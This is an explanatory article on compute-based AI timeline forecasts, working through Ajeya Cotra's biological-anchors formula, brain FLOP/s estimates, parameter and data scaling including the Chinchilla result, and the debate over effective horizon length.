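# Neural-network compute anchors for AI timelines

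## What is a compute anchor, and what is being multiplied?

A compute anchor is a reference quantity that forecasters use to guess how much computation it would take to train a given kind of AI system. Because the system does not exist yet, forecasters start with a related quantity they can estimate, such as the number of operations a human brain performs each second, and use it to estimate the training computation. A neural-network anchor multiplies the number of practice attempts the system needs by the length of each attempt and by the computation the system does per second while it practises.

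The best-known version is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which used a compute anchor as its main method for forecasting transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra quantified that effect in an interview with Daniel Filan, saying that the world economy doubles about every 25 years and would double every two and a half years with TAI.

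### The basic quantities

Computer scientists measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. Confusing the two makes an estimate wrong, because FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip or a brain, while FLOP measures the total computation in a training run. A computer that sustains 1e15 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by fifteen zeros) performs about 8.6e19 FLOP in a day. Ten such computers reach the same total in under two and a half hours if the work divides well among them.

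A neural network is in effect a very large formula containing adjustable numbers called parameters. Running the formula once from input to output is called a forward pass. In one forward pass, a language model takes in some text and produces a guess at the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In a simple network, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per forward pass, so a network with twice as many parameters takes about twice as much computation per pass. The ratio of computation to parameters differs between designs, but Cotra notes that it tends to stay the same as a given design grows.

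Training is the process that sets the parameters. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's method for lay readers, Holden Karnofsky describes it as trial and error on a massive scale. To train a network to tell dogs from cats, engineers might show it a million labelled photographs, with each one slightly adjusting the parameters so that the network is more likely to answer correctly on similar cases.

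Cotra's example of an automated customer-service agent includes both kinds of training that matter for the method. Engineers first pretrain a language model by having it predict text from a large, general collection of internet writing, then adapt it to transcripts of real service calls. Once the model is answering calls, customers or supervisors rate how well it did. A second model learns to predict those ratings, and engineers use its predictions to adjust the first model's parameters towards replies that would be rated highly. This last stage is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from a reward. An episode is one complete attempt, from the start to the final reward, such as a phone call for this agent or a whole game for a system that plays StarCraft.

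Cotra measures the length of an episode in subjective seconds rather than clock time, because engineers can run the same network quickly or slowly. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. In her example, repeated in a 2022 visual guide to her report by the research institute Epoch AI, people read three or four words of ordinary prose per second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. A model that ran on a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s but also read three or four thousand words per second would do about as much computation per subjective second as a person does. By this measure, GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading.

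### The product

In its simplest form the method is one line:

total FLOP = number of episodes × seconds per episode × FLOP/s of the agent

The agent is the network that acts, and the seconds are subjective. Suppose the agent runs at 1e12 FLOP/s, each episode lasts an hour, and it needs a million episodes to become good at its task. A million hours is 3.6e9 seconds of experience, a little over a century, and multiplying by 1e12 FLOP/s gives 3.6e21 FLOP. For scale, Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the training of GPT-3 at about 1e23 FLOP, a bit under thirty times as much.

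If each episode lasts one second instead and nothing else changes, the total drops to 1e18 FLOP. Karnofsky makes the same point when he says that a million tries at an hour-long task take more compute than a million tries at a one-second task. He adds that a long task may break up into short ones, a complication that has caused most of the arguments since. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay by doing so repeatedly, without a million attempts at whole essays.

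Cotra uses this kind of product to test a hypothesis as well as to make a forecast. She imagines an agent that learns unfamiliar video games as fast as a person does, running at 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, with an hour of play per data point. One hypothesis she considers implies that 7.5e8 data points would be enough to train it. Multiplying these figures gives 2.7e23 FLOP, which she estimates would cost little more than $2 million. Researchers had tried to build such agents and had not come close, which she took as substantial evidence against the hypothesis. It is decent evidence, though an agent can be affordable and still not exist because nobody has found the right way to train it.

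The product leaves out some of the computation. Learning from an attempt also requires a backward pass through the network, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so a more complete estimate would multiply by about three. Simulating the agent's environment takes compute too. In a passage that *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* quotes, Cotra argues that this amount is negligible when the agent deals only in text, code, images, audio or video. She thinks such environments are probably rich enough to train a transformative model, but says she is not confident of it.

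### Where the method came from

Forecasts based on brain hardware are older than Cotra's. She told Filan that they go back to the 1990s and to people such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. These forecasters estimated the computing power of the brain, followed the falling price of hardware, and expected human-level AI roughly when a brain-sized computer cost $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objected that a computer powerful enough to run a mind is not much use without the program, and that these forecasts left out the cost of searching for that program. In the small case above, running the finished agent for an hour takes 3.6e15 FLOP, and training it takes a million times as much.

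Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Cotra worked (now called Coefficient Giving), investigated both parts. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways of estimating the FLOP/s that would match the brain (*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, 2020). Cotra took his analysis as an input and asked what training would cost. She worked on her report between about May 2019 and July 2020 (*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, 2022). It grew out of discussions with two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. She posted it on the forum LessWrong that September as *Draft report on AI timelines*, and said that most of her effort had gone into the structure of the framework and that the numbers were still very much in flux. She called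 it a work in progress and warned readers not to take it as the view of either advisor or as Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

Open Philanthropy asked for the forecast to find out whether there was a good case for putting the chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years at tens of percent. If so, Cotra told Filan, it would spend more on AI risk and make more specific bets, since it could guess which institutions would build the technology and perhaps even which network designs they would use. If all the plausible dates had been 40 to 80 years away, slower work would have looked better, such as programmes for high-school students, broad public education, or talking to the parents of future AI researchers. The early end of the forecast therefore mattered most to Open Philanthropy, even though Cotra had more confidence in the middle.

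### What training requires, and what someone can pay for

To turn a training compute total into a date, Cotra splits the forecast into two parts. The first part, the requirement, is how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms and network designs of 2020. By "transformative model", she means a single trained model that would transform the world if many copies of it were at work. The second part, affordability, is the year when some developer could pay for that much compute.

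The second half depends on three trends, and Epoch AI summarises Cotra's assumptions about each. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for the same result every two to three years. The price of a given amount of computation halves about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches a cap of 1% of the largest country's GDP. Cotra also expected the gains in hardware and algorithms to level off eventually.

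Suppose a training run requires 1e30 FLOP, a figure invented for illustration. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a price that Cotra called optimistic for 2020, the run costs $10 trillion, and nobody attempts it. But if hardware and algorithms each improve twofold every two and a half years, the cost falls fourfold in that time and reaches $1 billion after about 17 years. Budgets grow in the meantime, and the forecast date is the year when they are large enough to cover the cost. Because the cost falls exponentially, even a large error in the requirement moves that date by only a few years. On these trends, a requirement ten times higher delays the date by about four years, or less if budgets are still growing.

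*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* cites Cotra's statement that she spent most of her time on the 2020 compute requirement and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending.

The forecast is built on compute partly for convenience, since compute can be counted in operations and ideas have no comparable unit. Epoch AI also notes that many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old before researchers had enough computing power to make them competitive. The compute in large training runs had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while one well-known measurement of algorithmic efficiency showed a 44-fold gain from 2012. But compute may not be the only constraint. Karnofsky points out that a developer also needs researchers, experiments and, above all, a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the task that matters, which could be prohibitively hard.

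### Why the answer is a range

Cotra told Filan that her estimate of the compute requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The top of the range is therefore about 10^22 times the bottom, which is roughly the ratio of a hundred light years to the width of a hair.

Some of that comes from multiplying the errors in each factor. If each of three factors could be ten times too high or too low, the total could be a thousand times too high or too low, a range of six orders of magnitude. At least one factor is far less certain than that. Cotra's examples of what might count as one attempt range from a language model guessing a single word, through a ten-minute game of StarCraft and an hour on a hard maths problem, to an animal's whole life, where the only feedback is whether it reproduces.

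The rest comes from disagreement about what to anchor on. Besides the neural-network anchors, Cotra considers others based on the human genome, a human lifetime or the whole course of evolution. She gives each anchor a probability distribution over training FLOP and a weight for how plausible she finds it. Her forecast uses the weighted mixture and reserves some probability for the case where every anchor is too low.

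The range is so wide that one could ask whether the exercise is worth doing. The obvious alternative is to chart what AI could do fifty years ago, twenty years ago and today, and extend the line. Cotra objects that nobody agrees on the vertical axis. She has heard some people say that AI has automated 0.1% of jobs and is therefore a thousand years away, and others say that it has solved vision, hearing and language and is therefore almost here. Filan suggested that replacing this axis with one from biology might only add false precision. Cotra replied that it adds information, and that she was really uncertain between something like 10 and 80 years, not between one year and a thousand. Her reply seems fair as long as compute is the main constraint. If it isn't, the biological axis can still be measured, but it doesn't track what limits progress.

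### Cotra's notation

The full report replaces the plain product with a formula in four symbols and an exponent:

Train FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. P is the number of parameters. K is a constant that scales the data requirement. The exponent α (alpha) determines how fast that requirement grows with the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters doubles the data needed when α = 1 and less than doubles it when α is below 1.

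F and H replace the agent's FLOP/s and the seconds per episode. K × P^α replaces the number of episodes. It is a scaling law, a formula researchers fit to the results of past training runs. In Cotra's version, the number of episodes therefore depends on the size of the model, whereas in the plain version it has to be looked up or guessed.

Because of that link, network size affects the training total in two ways. A larger network does more computing per second, which raises F, and it has more parameters to set, which raises the number of data points. By Cotra's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in F raises the training total about a hundredfold. An error in the estimate of the brain's computing power therefore produces a larger error in the total. Cotra told Filan that this estimate was the most important input to get right, even more important than H.

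## How are an agent's FLOP per second and the number of episodes estimated?

The estimate of F, the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, starts from the human brain. Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can measure their FLOP/s. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do the brain's cognitive tasks as well as the brain does. He thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough. Cotra multiplied that figure by ten to get F for a transformative model.

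### From synapses to FLOP/s

A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold. The resulting spike travels to the neuron's synapses, its junctions with other cells, where it slightly raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage. Neuroscientists often summarise the size of that change with one number, the synaptic weight. A parameter in an artificial network plays a similar role, since the network multiplies an incoming signal by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum. So it is natural to count a spike passing through a synapse as a few arithmetic operations.

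Cotra takes a figure of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses from Carlsmith's work, with each synapse passing a spike about 0.1 to 2 times per second. In her interview with Filan, she estimated that each spike takes 1 to 10 FLOP. Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives 1e13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ends gives 2e16. Her central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s corresponds to 1e15 synapses that each do about one operation per second.

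This calculation ignores processing inside the neurons. The brain has around 100 billion neurons, roughly a thousand times fewer than it has synapses, so their internal processing would make up most of the total only if each neuron did more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse. Many people find the argument too simple. Cotra told Filan that they usually object that the brain is mysterious and impressive, so it must hold a lot more computation in places that researchers haven't properly appreciated. Carlsmith looked at many such places, including non-neuronal cells called glia, chemicals that diffuse between cells, and the electric fields that neurons create, and by her account he found most of them not too plausible.

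Carlsmith counted the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms and got a plausible range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He also scaled up from parts of the brain whose function engineers can already approximate, such as the retina and the visual cortex. He gave this method less weight, partly because nobody is sure what the visual cortex does, but he took it as weak evidence that the range isn't much too low. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, and the brain has a known energy budget, which together put a rough upper limit on its computation. Carlsmith thought there was less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 1e21 FLOP/s to match the brain.

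Published estimates span a wider range than Carlsmith's. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists Eric Drexler's estimate of less than 1e15, which he reached by comparing narrow AI systems with the brain regions that do similar jobs. It also lists Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's estimates of 1e18, 1e22 and 1e25 for emulating a brain at three levels of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the compute needed to reproduce the brain's own workings, whereas Carlsmith estimated the compute needed only to match its performance on tasks, which a computer might achieve in a different way.

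I would not rely heavily on any of these numbers, and neither did Carlsmith, who called them back-of-the-envelope calculations. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of contexts. The experts he consulted disagreed partly about where the burden of proof lies. Some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start from the full biophysical complexity and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. He also warned that the people who agreed to talk to him may tend towards low estimates.

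It is easier to show that a given FLOP/s would be enough than to show that less would not be, and the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's. So 1e15 FLOP/s is a fair central guess at how much is enough, but poor evidence about the minimum.

### Cotra's factor of ten

Cotra's best guess for the human brain is 1e15 FLOP per second, and she makes two adjustments to reach 1e16 for a transformative model. She told Filan that such a model need not be quite as powerful as a brain or do quite as many things, which might lower the estimate by a factor of ten if engineers' designs were as good as evolution's. But human designs tend to be worse than nature's by a couple of orders of magnitude, so she raises the estimate by a factor of about 100.

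She bases the second adjustment on comparisons between artefacts and organs. An eye has many more megapixels than a camera, takes up less space, and takes far fewer calories to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but are much more expensive to manufacture. The result depends on the metric, and the comparisons don't show which metric is right for a neural network. She meant the factor to apply to a model trained in 2020, and expected designs to keep improving after that.

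Running a model of this size was already feasible. Carlsmith puts a V100, a common AI chip of the time, at about 1e14 FLOP/s and $10,000. A hundred of them would therefore supply 1e16 FLOP/s for about $1 million if the model could use them fully, though he cautions that memory or the speed of moving data can be the bottleneck instead. In Cotra's framework, however, training such a model was not yet feasible, and the compute required for training depends on how many parameters the model has.

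### From FLOP/s to parameters

Cotra calculates the parameter count P by dividing F by the FLOP per second that each parameter contributes. That rate is the number of FLOP per parameter in one forward pass, multiplied by the number of forward passes the model makes each second.

Cotra estimates that typical network designs use between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass. A plain feedforward network is near the bottom of this range because it does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Networks that reuse each parameter many times within a pass have higher values. Some pure image-processing models exceed 100, though she thinks these models are a poor guide to a transformative model.

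She expects between 0.1 and 10 passes per second to be sufficient, and gives three reasons:

- If parameters are broadly like synapses, each should come into use as often as a synapse passes a spike, or 0.1 to 2 times per second.
- If the model works mainly in language and handles one token per pass, it should keep pace with a person. People speak about 2.5 words per second, read about 4 and type slightly more than one.
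- If each pass is an action, the model may have to match human reactions. These take about 250 milliseconds for most people and closer to 100 for fighter pilots and competitive gamers, which means 4 to 10 passes per second.

These figures assume a model that works at human speed. During training, engineers could run the same network thousands of times faster.

Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model with an F of 1e16 would then have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra expects the ratio to be towards the high end, because a network that does more computation per parameter needs fewer parameters and therefore less data. She uses a ratio of about 30, which puts the centre of her distribution near 3e14 parameters, within the range for the number of synapses in the human brain.

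Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* rounds this step differently, using about 10 FLOP per parameter, which gives about 1e15 parameters (GPT-3 has about 1e11). By Cotra's scaling law, the larger network needs about two and a half times as much data, even though the difference in parameter count looks small compared with a range of four orders of magnitude.

The ratio is typical of current designs, but other designs can depart from it. Cotra points out that Deep Blue, the chess computer, did an enormous amount of computation with only a small set of learned parameters. Mixture-of-experts models do relatively little computation per parameter, because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The parameters active on each pass determine F for such a model, but training has to set all of its parameters, and Cotra's formula does not specify which of the two counts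 to use for P.

### From parameters to episodes

Cotra uses the scaling law K × P^α to estimate the number of data points from the parameter count P, where each data point is a stretch of experience of length H. In Part 2 of her report, she uses theory and past training runs to set probability distributions for K and α. Her worked example uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

With α at 0.8, doubling the parameters multiplies the data by about 1.74, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 6.3. Bigger networks therefore need more data in total but less per parameter. At 3e14 parameters, the formula gives about 6.5e14 data points, roughly two per parameter. At GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, it gives 1.7e12, nearly ten per parameter. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 3e11 tokens, which is about a sixth of the formula's figure if one token is one data point.

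In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a result that changed the exponent. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens to find the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. They found that both should increase in equal proportion, so a model twice as large should get twice as many tokens. In practice, this means about 20 tokens per parameter. To test the rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large and was trained on a quarter as much data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tasks.

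In Cotra's notation the Chinchilla rule is K = 20 and α = 1. Setting the two rules side by side for three sizes of network shows where the change bites:

| Network | Parameters | Data points, Cotra's fit | Data points, 20 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's video-game agent | 3e9 | 6.5e10 | 6e10 |
| GPT-3 | 1.75e11 | 1.7e12 | 3.5e12 |
| Cotra's transformative model | 3e14 | 6.5e14 | 6e15 |

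The rules give the same requirement at about 4 billion parameters. Above that size, the Chinchilla rule gives a larger one, which is about nine times as large for the transformative model. Under the hardware and algorithm trends that Cotra assumed, this difference delays the forecast by somewhat under four years.

nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, shared the paper on the AI Alignment Forum and suggested that it affected Cotra's method. Jacob Hilton replied, using much the same arithmetic, that a model 100,000 times larger than current ones would need ten times more compute than Cotra had estimated, because 100,000 to the power 0.2 is ten. He thought this made the forecast a few years later for anyone who trusts the neural-network anchors.

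Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the discovery ought to bring advanced AI closer, since developers could now reach any given level of performance with less compute. nostalgebraist agreed that this was true in the real world, but pointed out that some improvements in efficiency make the method's forecast later. Cotra fixes the model's size in advance, based on the brain, so even if researchers find a way to make smaller models better, the formula still requires a model that uses just as much compute to run.

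Kokotajlo responded by lowering the estimate of how many parameters the model needs. If F shrinks along with P, a network about three times smaller offsets the whole ninefold increase in data. That reduction is modest, given that Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size. Chinchilla's result doesn't prove that the brain-based estimate should fall by the same factor, because Cotra didn't derive that estimate from the performance of language models. But raising the data requirement without lowering the model size ignores the part of DeepMind's result that reduces the compute estimate.

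There are three more reasons not to make too much of the factor of nine. Cotra's distribution for α was broad and, as nostalgebraist noted, already gave substantial weight to linear or faster growth. Applying the new rule to a network with 3e14 parameters also means extrapolating to nearly 20,000 times the size of the largest of the 400-odd models behind it. Finally, DeepMind measured text prediction, in which feedback arrives with every token, and the same exponent may not hold for reinforcement learning.

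### Why F counts almost twice

F affects the training total both directly and through P, because Cotra fixes the ratio between them at about 30. For a given horizon, the total therefore grows as F × F^0.8 = F^1.8, so a tenfold increase in F multiplies it by about 63. Under the Chinchilla rule, the total grows as F^2, so the same increase multiplies it by 100.

Carlsmith's range for the brain, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, covers four orders of magnitude, and Cotra's exponent widens this to more than seven in the training total. Cotra's net factor of ten between the brain and the model changes the total by a factor of 63 by itself. The choice between K = 1,700 with α = 0.8 and K = 20 with α = 1 makes a minor difference by comparison.

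An error in the ratio affects the estimate less than an error in F. If a model runs at 1e16 FLOP/s but does ten times as much computation per parameter as Cotra assumed, F stays the same and only the data requirement falls, by a factor of about six.

### The video-game agent

Cotra also applied the full formula to the agent that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, to see whether the neural-network anchors could explain why nobody had built such an agent by 2020.

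She assumed a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds, and a person takes several hours to get good at a new game. She used animals to estimate the size of the network. Mice can learn fairly complex behaviour, and the evidence for smaller animals is more ambiguous. A mouse brain has about 1e12 synapses, or 1e12 FLOP/s at one operation per synapse per second. She supposed the agent's network could be somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain but had to be larger than a bee's, and chose 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3e9 parameters.

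The scaling law then asks for 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8, or about 6.5e10 data points. Each is an hour of play, so the agent would play for over seven million subjective years. The total is

3,600 × 1e11 × 6.5e10 ≈ 2e25 FLOP

At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, this costs about $200 million. Cotra was not surprised that no such agent existed, because it would not be particularly valuable.

The formula printed in her report has an error. It uses 1e11 in the scaling law where the parameter count belongs, which gives a total of about 4e26 FLOP and a cost of about $4 billion. Her answer of 2e25 FLOP comes from the 3e9 parameters stated in her text. The error doesn't affect her conclusion, but anyone who copies the printed formula will get a total more than 16 times too high.

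If the human genome fixed the number of parameters, as a rival hypothesis holds, training this same agent would take only 7.5e8 data points and cost $2 million, compared with 6.5e10 data points and $200 million under the scaling law. Cotra took the $2 million price as evidence against the hypothesis, because researchers would probably have spent that much by 2020. Few would have spent $200 million on a novelty, so the agent's absence is compatible with the neural-network anchors. But it gives them little support, since we would expect its absence under any theory in which the agent is expensive to train.

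Chinchilla hardly changes the example. At 3e9 parameters the newer rule asks for 6e10 data points, and the total stays at about 2e25.

### Estimating F without the brain

In 2020 no artificial system came close enough to human performance, so the brain was the natural reference. A forecaster can now start with a working language model. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so the FLOP per token is roughly twice the number of active parameters. This estimate leaves out the computation that relates each token to the text before it, which grows as the text gets longer.

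Mistral Large 4, a model from October 2026, has 49 billion active parameters and therefore spends about 1e11 FLOP on each token. F is this number multiplied by the number of tokens in a subjective second. At Cotra's reading speed of about four words, or around five tokens, per second, F is about 5e11. Her figure for a transformative model is 20,000 times higher, and Carlsmith's central figure for the brain is 2,000 times higher. Older models have a similar F. GPT-3, for example, used all 175 billion of its parameters on every token, which gives an F of nearly 2e12.

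How fast a company serves a model does not affect F, because F counts operations per subjective second, not per second of clock time.

The comparison depends on how many tokens a model uses on a task. Many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a model writes ten tokens for each one that a person would have read or spoken, it does ten times as much computation on the same work, and one could argue that F should be ten times higher. Raising F to 1e16 this way would take 20,000 tokens for each one of the person's.

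The training total scales with almost the square of F, so the choice of starting point affects it far more than anything else in this part of the method. Replacing 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and 3e14 parameters with 5e11 and 49 billion, while keeping 20 data points per parameter, reduces the total by a factor of about a hundred million for any given horizon.

The 5e11 figure may still be too low, because it is based on a current model, Mistral Large 4, and a transformative model may have to be much larger. The brain-based figure of 1e16 describes something that can certainly do the work, but it shows only how much compute is enough, not how much is necessary. If a model does a job well at a few times 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, then 1e16 was far more than that job needed. Whether doing such jobs is enough to make a model transformative depends a good deal on how far ahead they require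 it to plan, and therefore on H.

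## How long must a training episode be?

In her 2020 report, Cotra called the effective horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible. Three years is about a hundred million seconds, and training compute grows in proportion to H, so the choice of H alone can change the total by eight orders of magnitude. H is hard to pin down partly because AI researchers use the word "horizon" for several different quantities.

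### Four quantities with similar names

The video game Dota 2 helps separate them. In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. A system called OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019.

For OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, an episode was a whole game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action 7.5 times per second, so it took about 20,000 actions per game.

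The discount horizon is a setting in the learning algorithm. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually give a reward less weight the later it comes, multiplying it by a number slightly below 1, written γ (gamma), for each step of delay. If a step lasts T seconds, the discount horizon is T/(1 − γ), and a reward that far ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) gives γ as 1 − 1/6300. At 0.133 seconds per step, the discount horizon was 14 minutes, so at the start of a 45-minute game, winning counted for about 4% of its full value.

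OpenAI Five learned from 34-second slices of play, never from 14 minutes at once, and the algorithm passed corrections back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. But the network also predicted how much reward was still to come, and the algorithm used that prediction at the end of each slice in place of the rest of the game. An action could therefore get credit for effects that came minutes later. Raiman and colleagues trained small networks to read OpenAI Five's internal state, and could often use them to predict which building the team would attack 30 to 90 seconds in advance.

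Effective horizon length, the H in Cotra's formula, is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model helped. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her full definition, in which H depends on how long an action's consequences take to play out, how often feedback arrives, how noisy or biased that feedback is, how much luck affects the outcome, and whether rare situations matter a great deal.

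H can therefore be shorter than an episode. OpenAI Five received rewards for killing opponents and collecting resources as well as for winning, so much of its feedback came before the game ended. If luck decides many games, H can also be longer than an episode, because a single result is weak evidence that a change helped.

In reply to a comment on her draft, Cotra gave a simple case where doubling H should double the compute needed for training. If someone inserts a blank screen after every frame of an Atari game, the model has to process twice as many frames to learn the same thing. She agreed that the relationship might not be linear in less artificial cases. Researchers have since run experiments to test this.

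The research organisation METR uses "time horizon" in yet another sense, to mean the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives the example of a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. This figure measures what the finished model can do, not how long its training episodes were. A model trained only on short episodes could have a long time horizon if its skills carry over to longer tasks.

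METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve other people. METR (2026) notes that none of its tasks involves repeated interaction with a person, so there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year time horizon could replace an employee on a three-year project.

Cotra used Dota to argue that H can be much shorter than an episode. She put a game at about 20 minutes and OpenAI Five's horizon at about 2 minutes, and attributed the difference to the agent's very strong combat tactics, which made up for mediocre strategy. The published figures weaken this example, because games lasted about 45 minutes and the discount horizon was 14 minutes, a ratio of roughly three to one instead of ten to one. Berner and colleagues also took a skilled agent with a three-minute discount horizon and trained it further with longer ones. It played better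 with horizons of up to 6 to 12 minutes, so looking further ahead evidently helped even an agent with superb tactics. All of these are discount horizons, which limit how far ahead the algorithm looks but don't measure H.

### Cotra's three ranges

Cotra could not narrow H down, so she divided the possible values into three ranges and treated each as a separate hypothesis. Within each range she used a log-uniform distribution, which makes every tenfold band equally likely.

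| Hypothesis | Range of H | Median | Her probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds (17 minutes) | 32 seconds | 20% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 30% |
| Long horizon | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | about 1 year | 15% |

The remaining 35% goes to her other anchors and to the possibility that all the anchors are too low. The report's text gives the long range a lower limit of 8.8 hours, which seems to be a slip. 8.8 hours is the median of the medium range, and using it as the lower limit would give the long range a median of about two months. Her median of one year and her statement that each range spans three orders of magnitude both require a lower limit of 1.7 weeks.

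The shortest value, one second, is close to the horizon of problems with the quickest feedback that researchers already train on, such as predicting the next word. The longest, 32 years, is longer than a person in the ancestral environment took to grow up and have children. Each median is about a thousand times the one before. If prices and algorithms follow the trends in Cotra's forecast, it takes a little over 12 years before a fixed budget can cover a thousandfold increase in required compute, so moving from the short median to the long one, which is two such increases, delays the date by about 25 years.

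### The argument for long horizons

Cotra's reason for taking the long range seriously comes from evolution, and it has four steps:

1. A transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does.
2. The learning algorithms that people write by hand are far less efficient than that, and they don't seem likely to catch up soon.
3. Researchers would therefore have to train the ability to learn, by using a hand-written algorithm to find a model that has its own, better way of learning. This is meta-learning.
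4. Evolution selected animals for learning ability over generations that lasted months or years. So it may take about that much experience to tell which of two similar models is the better learner.

This claim is only about the length of each data point. The idea that training would take as much computation as evolution did is a separate anchor, which she finds much less likely. She calls the generation-length figure a naive default.

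**Does a transformative model need to learn like a person?** Cotra considers two ways one model could speed up economic growth tenfold. It could take over a wide range of jobs almost immediately, which would require learning each job as quickly as a new employee. Or it could speed up research on some other powerful technology, which would require mastering a field faster than human researchers could teach it. Her definition of a transformative model allows only a few years between training and the change in growth, which leaves no time to build a separate model for each job.

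A slower or more piecemeal transformation requires less. She thinks models trained with short horizons could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the paid work people do, including telemarketing, scheduling, copy-editing, and repetitive factory jobs such as tying knots and folding. This work doesn't require the model to learn an unfamiliar field by itself.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, objects more generally to arguments of this kind because engineers often reach a goal without copying the way nature reached it. Before the first aeroplanes, someone could have made a decent forecast by comparing the power-to-weight ratio of engines with that of birds. A forecaster who first wanted to know how birds stay up so long without flapping would have expected a much longer wait. On this view, Cotra has to show both that human-like learning is necessary and that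 it won't follow quickly once everything else is in place. Her research example supports the first point fairly well, because a discovery that nobody has made yet isn't in any training data. Her jobs example is weaker, since a model that has already read the manuals for most jobs has less to learn than a person starting out.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the hand-written algorithm used to train nearly all large networks, seems to need far more experience than people do. Cotra notes that professional players reach the top in StarCraft or Dota after a few years of practice. OpenAI Five trained on 7,000 subjective years of Dota, and DeepMind's AlphaStar on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft. She suspects that people learn faster because they can reason about what a particular experience means, while SGD applies the same rule to every data point. After decades of use, SGD had not become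 dramatically more efficient.

The comparison somewhat understates SGD's data efficiency, because OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had to learn things that people already know when they play their first game, whether from years of ordinary life or from what evolution built into the brain. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah thinks networks will continue to need more data than people, because evolution can build in prior knowledge that engineers find hard to supply. For a model already trained on a large part of human writing, the relevant figure is how much more data it needs to learn its next skill.

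**Does learning ability have to come from meta-learning on long episodes?** OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, with feedback on every token, but the model still developed a basic form of learning and could do some new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. In 2020, Cotra was not very impressed by this, because a person could do the tasks from the description alone in under a minute. As far as she knew, no system had yet learned something that takes a person several minutes to learn. She thought this might be because the models were too small and their training horizons too short.

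The evidence at the time could not separate those two explanations. If size was the problem, larger models trained on short feedback would gradually become able to learn over longer periods, and long episodes might never be necessary. A METR time horizon of nearly five hours is only weak support for this explanation, because finishing a five-hour task isn't the same as learning a new skill over five hours, and more recent models have also had other kinds of training.

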